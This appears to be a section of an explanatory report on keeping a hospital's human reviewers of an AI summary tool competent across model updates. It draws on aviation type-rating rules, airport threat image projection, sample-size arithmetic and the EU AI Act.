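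On a mixed team, people who rely on different cues check the same output. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues on recognising AI writing, a majority vote of five readers held up well on new models, but a hospital could more easily afford two. In the earlier invented example, the code reviewer caught 80% of the errors that a comparison with the chart would reveal and 10% of those that take medical knowledge to see, while the doctor caught 60% and 70%. Suppose both read every summary and the hospital rechecks anything that either of them flags. If their misses are unrelated, the pair will catch 92% of the first kind (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) and 73% of the second (1 − 0.9 × 0.3). When 70% of all errors are of the first kind, the pair will catch 86% of the total, compared with 59% for the reviewer alone and 63% for the doctor alone.

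Two doctors would also catch 86% if their misses were unrelated. But people with the same training probably miss many of the same errors, and if two doctors missed all the same ones, the second would add nothing. The case for a mixed team therefore depends on how often its members miss the same errors. The hospital could measure this by giving two people the same faulty summaries to check separately.

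The pair takes twice as long to read everything and raises more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of sound summaries, together they will flag up to 19%, or about 180 of every 950 instead of 95.

### What retraining costs

The yearly cost of retraining one overseer is

hours = number of changes × hours of training from scratch × (1 − saving)

where the saving is the share of training time that earlier experience makes unnecessary. This is the percent transfer that flight instructors use. If training from scratch takes 40 hours and earlier experience saves a quarter, each change costs 30 hours. Six model changes a year then cost 180 hours per overseer, about a tenth of a full-time job.

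The figure of a quarter is an assumption. In the early experiment on mental multiplication, about a quarter of the gain carried over, but that experiment measured how well people did on a new task, not how much time they saved in learning it. The hospital could find its own figure by comparing how long experienced reviewers and new recruits take to reach the same standard on a new model.

The saving affects whether specialists or generalists lose fewer hours. Suppose the six changes come from three systems that each change twice a year. A generalist who covers all three retrains six times a year, and a specialist in one retrains twice. Suppose also that each specialist loses 80 hours a year because work is unevenly spread between the systems. The table shows the total hours lost per person.

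| Saving from earlier experience | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 160 |
| 25% | 180 | 140 |
| 50% | 120 | 120 |
| 75% | 60 | 100 |
| 90% | 24 | 88 |

The two cost the same when the generalist's four extra rounds of retraining take as long as the specialist's idle time:

break-even saving = 1 − 80 / (4 × 40) = 50%

With less transfer than that, specialists are cheaper. The break-even point depends heavily on the other figures. If specialists were idle for only 20 hours a year, the break-even point would be 87.5%. If training from scratch took 20 hours instead of 40, generalists would be cheaper at any saving above zero.

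The table is also based on the assumption that generalists and specialists save the same share of their training time. If varied experience helped generalists save 50% while specialists saved 25%, generalists would lose 120 hours and specialists 140. No study of overseers has shown such an advantage, so planning on it would be risky.

A generalist who divides her time equally among three systems also sees only a third as many outputs from each as a specialist does, so she will take about three times as long to encounter the same number of errors from each. Where a missed error could kill a patient, this delay may matter more than a few days of idle time.

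### How aviation grades a change of aircraft

To command a jet or other large aircraft in the United States, a pilot needs a type rating, a permanent endorsement for that type on the pilot's certificate. When a manufacturer releases a new version, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether the existing rating covers it and how much extra training pilots need. *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) explains how the FAA decides.

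The manufacturer chooses a base aircraft that pilots already know, lists the differences in the new aircraft that could affect training, and proposes a training level from A to E for each. In the FAA's sample tables, a small change in where a guidance display starts gets Level A, a new audio system gets Level B, and a new kind of speedbrake gets Level D. The highest level sets the minimum training for moving between the two aircraft.

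The table summarises the levels. Its last column suggests what each might mean for people who check an AI model.

| Level | Training for pilots | Check afterwards | Possible equivalent for overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Handout or bulletin | None at the time | A note on what has changed |
| B | Lecture or computer-based course | On the task or system concerned | A short course with examples |
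| C | Practice on a device that simulates individual systems | On particular systems or manoeuvres | Practice on one failure type, with feedback |
| D | Practice on a device that simulates manoeuvres in real time | Partial proficiency check | Practice on whole outputs with mixed errors |
| E | Full flight simulator or aircraft | Full proficiency check | The same training as a new recruit |

Only Level E can lead to a separate type rating. According to a notice reproduced by Justia (2007), the FAA put the move between the Boeing 767-200 and 767-400 one level lower, at Level D, because of differences in displays and switch positions. The Airbus A320, A330 and A340 handle so similarly, according to the same notice, that recent experience on one could count towards the requirement for another.

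A board of FAA staff then tests the manufacturer's proposal. One of its tests, T2, measures transfer fairly directly. Pilots who know the base aircraft but have not trained on the new one fly selected manoeuvres in the base aircraft and then in the new one, though a simulator can replace either. If they perform acceptably, the two aircraft handle similarly enough for Level B, C or D. If they don't, the new aircraft gets Level E and a separate rating.

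T2 tests whether pilots are good enough without training, so it doesn't need a transfer ratio, which measures how much of their skill carried over. A hospital could test its reviewers the same way, and would often find the result more useful than a transfer ratio.

Pilots who pass T2 may still need to learn the new aircraft's systems. In the next test, T3, they take the proposed training and a flight check, then fly in realistic conditions with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA adds the realistic flying because the check samples a pilot's skill only in a "limited and highly structured environment". Tests in which overseers are told to look for errors have the same weakness.

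Pilots who fly several related aircraft resemble generalist overseers. Under FAA rules, they must meet the requirements for every pair of aircraft that applies to them. The board can also require them to practise, within a set period, an important emergency procedure that regular checks might otherwise leave out for years. A generalist overseer would need similar practice with the rare but dangerous errors of each system she oversees.

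*CS-FCD Issue 2* (2021), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out a similar procedure for determining whether an aircraft is a new type or a variant of an existing one.

These procedures can fail when the list of differences is incomplete. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots who had flown the previous 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer-based course that did not mention the software.

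Congress later required changes to the evaluations. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that evaluations for airliners with 30 or more passenger seats must now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from both American and foreign carriers. A hospital that tests a new model with only its best reviewer could similarly underestimate how much training the others need.

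### What an equivalent for model updates would need

The hospital would first need to know when its model changes. An airline can see that it has bought a different aircraft, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can alter the model without changing the model's name or appearance. The hospital could use its contract to require notice of changes to the model, and keep using a fixed version until its reviewers are ready for the next one.

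It would also need a list of differences between the two models' errors, which is harder to produce than a list of differences between aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer knows which switches it moved, but an AI developer may know how it changed the training without knowing which new errors will result. Someone has to run the same records through both versions and have experts mark the errors. The list should show how common each type of error is in each version, because the rates can differ even when the types stay the same, as they did between the models that Khairy and colleagues compared.

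The next step would be an equivalent of T2, in which a few experienced reviewers judge outputs from the old version and then from the new one, without being told what has changed. The hospital should set the pass mark beforehand, as the FAA does, and include plenty of sound outputs in the test. If the reviewers' catch rate doesn't fall and their false alarm rate doesn't rise, a written note may be enough. If they do badly on one type of failure, they could practise only that type.

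Small updates can also add up. The FAA says the choice of base aircraft should allow its board to consider all the changes over a design's lifetime, not just the most recent ones. If the hospital compared each version only with the previous one, it might issue six written notes while its reviewers' training became outdated. It should therefore also compare the newest version with the one the reviewers were last fully trained on.

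Developers have a reason to play down the differences, because an upgrade sells better if customers don't have to retrain anyone. The FAA lets manufacturers propose the levels, but its own board makes the final decision. For AI models, the hospital could do the grading itself, or a group of hospitals could share the work and cost.

Even after a successful test, the first weeks with a new version would be risky. The FAA can recommend that an experienced colleague supervise newly qualified pilots for a time. The hospital could similarly have a second person read some of the summaries after each update.

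The biggest obstacle is how quickly models are replaced. Airlines fly an aircraft for decades, so a long evaluation is worthwhile. If a model lasts six months, a three-month test is of little use.

### Planting errors in the work

An overseer may never learn of an error she missed. Airport security screeners have the same problem, and airports deal with it partly through threat image projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how it works and study four years of results from a European airport.

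The system adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the image of a real passenger's bag. At this airport, it did so for 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If it didn't, someone inspects the bag. The system records each added image as caught or missed.

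The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to work on radar monitoring and industrial inspection that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

The hospital could change a dose in a correct summary or delete an allergy from it, then tell the reviewer after she gives her verdict. Its software would have to restore the correct text before anyone filed the summary, whether or not she caught the error. Planting errors would also make them more common, which should help reviewers catch them, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

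Screeners who catch more planted threat images also seem to be better at catching real threats. Buser and colleagues compared how often screeners caught planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study by other researchers found a link in one dataset but not in another.

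However, screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners rated a sample of these images, and 34% had visible flaws, an unrealistic scenario or both. Similarly, if the wording of an error inserted into a summary doesn't match the sentences around it, the reviewer might learn to spot the hospital's edits instead of the model's mistakes.

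People may also come to recognise the particular items that are planted. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but the average catch rate still rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. Screeners may also wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system says that it planted nothing, and a reviewer could make the same mistake about a summary that she was right to suspect.

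The airport's records had no usable false alarm rate. The system gave only the total number of bags without a planted image that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. So the records can't show whether a screener with a high catch rate was skilled or just rejected more bags. The hospital could check for false alarms by having an expert recheck a random sample of the summaries each reviewer flags.

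The most serious limit for transfer is that the hospital can plant only the errors it knows about. If it reuses the old model's errors after an upgrade, it will learn whether the reviewer still catches those, but not whether she catches the new model's. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of items that represents what screeners have to find. If one of the new model's summaries in 50 is faulty, someone would have to check about 5,000 to collect 100 real errors, which would take 500 hours at six minutes each. A faster compromise would be to find 20 real errors and write several variations of each.

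### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose the reviewer caught 90% of planted errors with the old model, and the hospital wants to know if her catch rate has fallen to 75% with the new one. The number of planted errors it needs for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the hospital will wrongly conclude that the rate has changed in only 5% of cases in which it hasn't. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the hospital will detect a real fall of this size four times in five. The result is

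n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97

A slightly more exact formula gives 100. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more planted errors, about 200 per version for a fall from 90% to 80% and nearly 700 for a fall from 90% to 85%. If the hospital already knew the old rate precisely from a long record, about 40 planted errors on the new version would be enough to detect the fall to 75%.

If the reviewer checks 200 summaries a day and 3% contain planted errors, she will see six of these a day and need about 17 working days to see 100. A generalist who splits her time evenly among three systems would need about 50 working days to see 100 from each. The hospital could get an answer sooner by planting more errors, but errors would then be unusually common, which would probably make the measured catch rate higher than normal.

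Pooling results also saves time, since five reviewers together would meet 100 planted errors in less than four days. This would show whether the team's average had fallen, but it could hide one reviewer's very poor results. The reviewers should get different errors. If all five see the same 20, one unusually hard error can lower everyone's score, and the results will be less reliable than the formula implies.

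Buser and colleagues also arrived at about 100, but for a different purpose. They wanted to know how many planted images it takes to tell better screeners from worse ones. With about 100 each, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners came from real differences and the rest from chance. Reliability rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

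new reliability = k × old reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

Here k is how many times longer the new test is. Doubling the test to 200 images would raise the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82. For decisions that affect a person's job, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481 images per screener over six months. By the last six months it would have taken 728, more than any screener saw, because nearly everyone was doing well and their scores differed little.

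At six planted errors a day, the hospital's reviewer would need about 80 working days to see 481 of them. Her results could give an early warning that a new model is causing trouble, but the model might be close to being replaced before there were enough results to decide fairly whether she should keep her job.

### What European law asks

Three articles of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, directly concern overseers' competence. In the Act, a provider is roughly whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one, such as the hospital.

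| Article | Who has to act | What they have to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Support the development of AI literacy among their staff | February 2025, in its present form since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

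The dates reflect recent amendments, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026) and which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which would have applied from August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

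The amendments also weakened Article 4, which used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for small companies. Organisations must still consider their staff's experience and the context in which they use a system, but a general course on AI could probably satisfy the article.

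The European Commission's *Article 14* is more specific. It requires a high-risk system to reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to understand "the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system". Overseers must also be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, and they must stay aware that people tend to rely too much on AI. All of these requirements except the last concern the particular system rather than AI in general.

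Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital would have to choose overseers with the "necessary competence", but it could organise the work as it liked, using specialists, generalists or mixed teams.

Together, Articles 14 and 26 seem to require people to be competent with the specific system they oversee. If an upgrade substantially changed a model's errors, a hospital that gave its reviewers no new information would struggle to argue that they still had the necessary competence. But neither article sets a number of training hours, a test or a timetable for requalifying people after an update, and neither has an equivalent of the FAA's five levels.

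More detail may come from the European Commission, which has to issue guidelines on both articles. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the draft guidance of May 2026 covered only which systems count as high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow. The hospital's summary tool might not count as high-risk, depending on its intended purpose and, if it is a medical device, on whether it needs an outside assessment.

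If a high-risk system is already on the market when these rules start to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing the underlying model could well be a significant change, so an upgrade might trigger the duty to provide competent oversight while making the overseers' experience less useful.

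The Act comes closest to requiring a team when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't say that the two should rely on different cues, so both could make the same mistake.

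Many organisations have little evidence that their overseers are competent. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A record of the planted errors each reviewer caught or missed, and the false alarms they raised, while working with the current model would be much better evidence of competence than a chart showing who is responsible for oversight.
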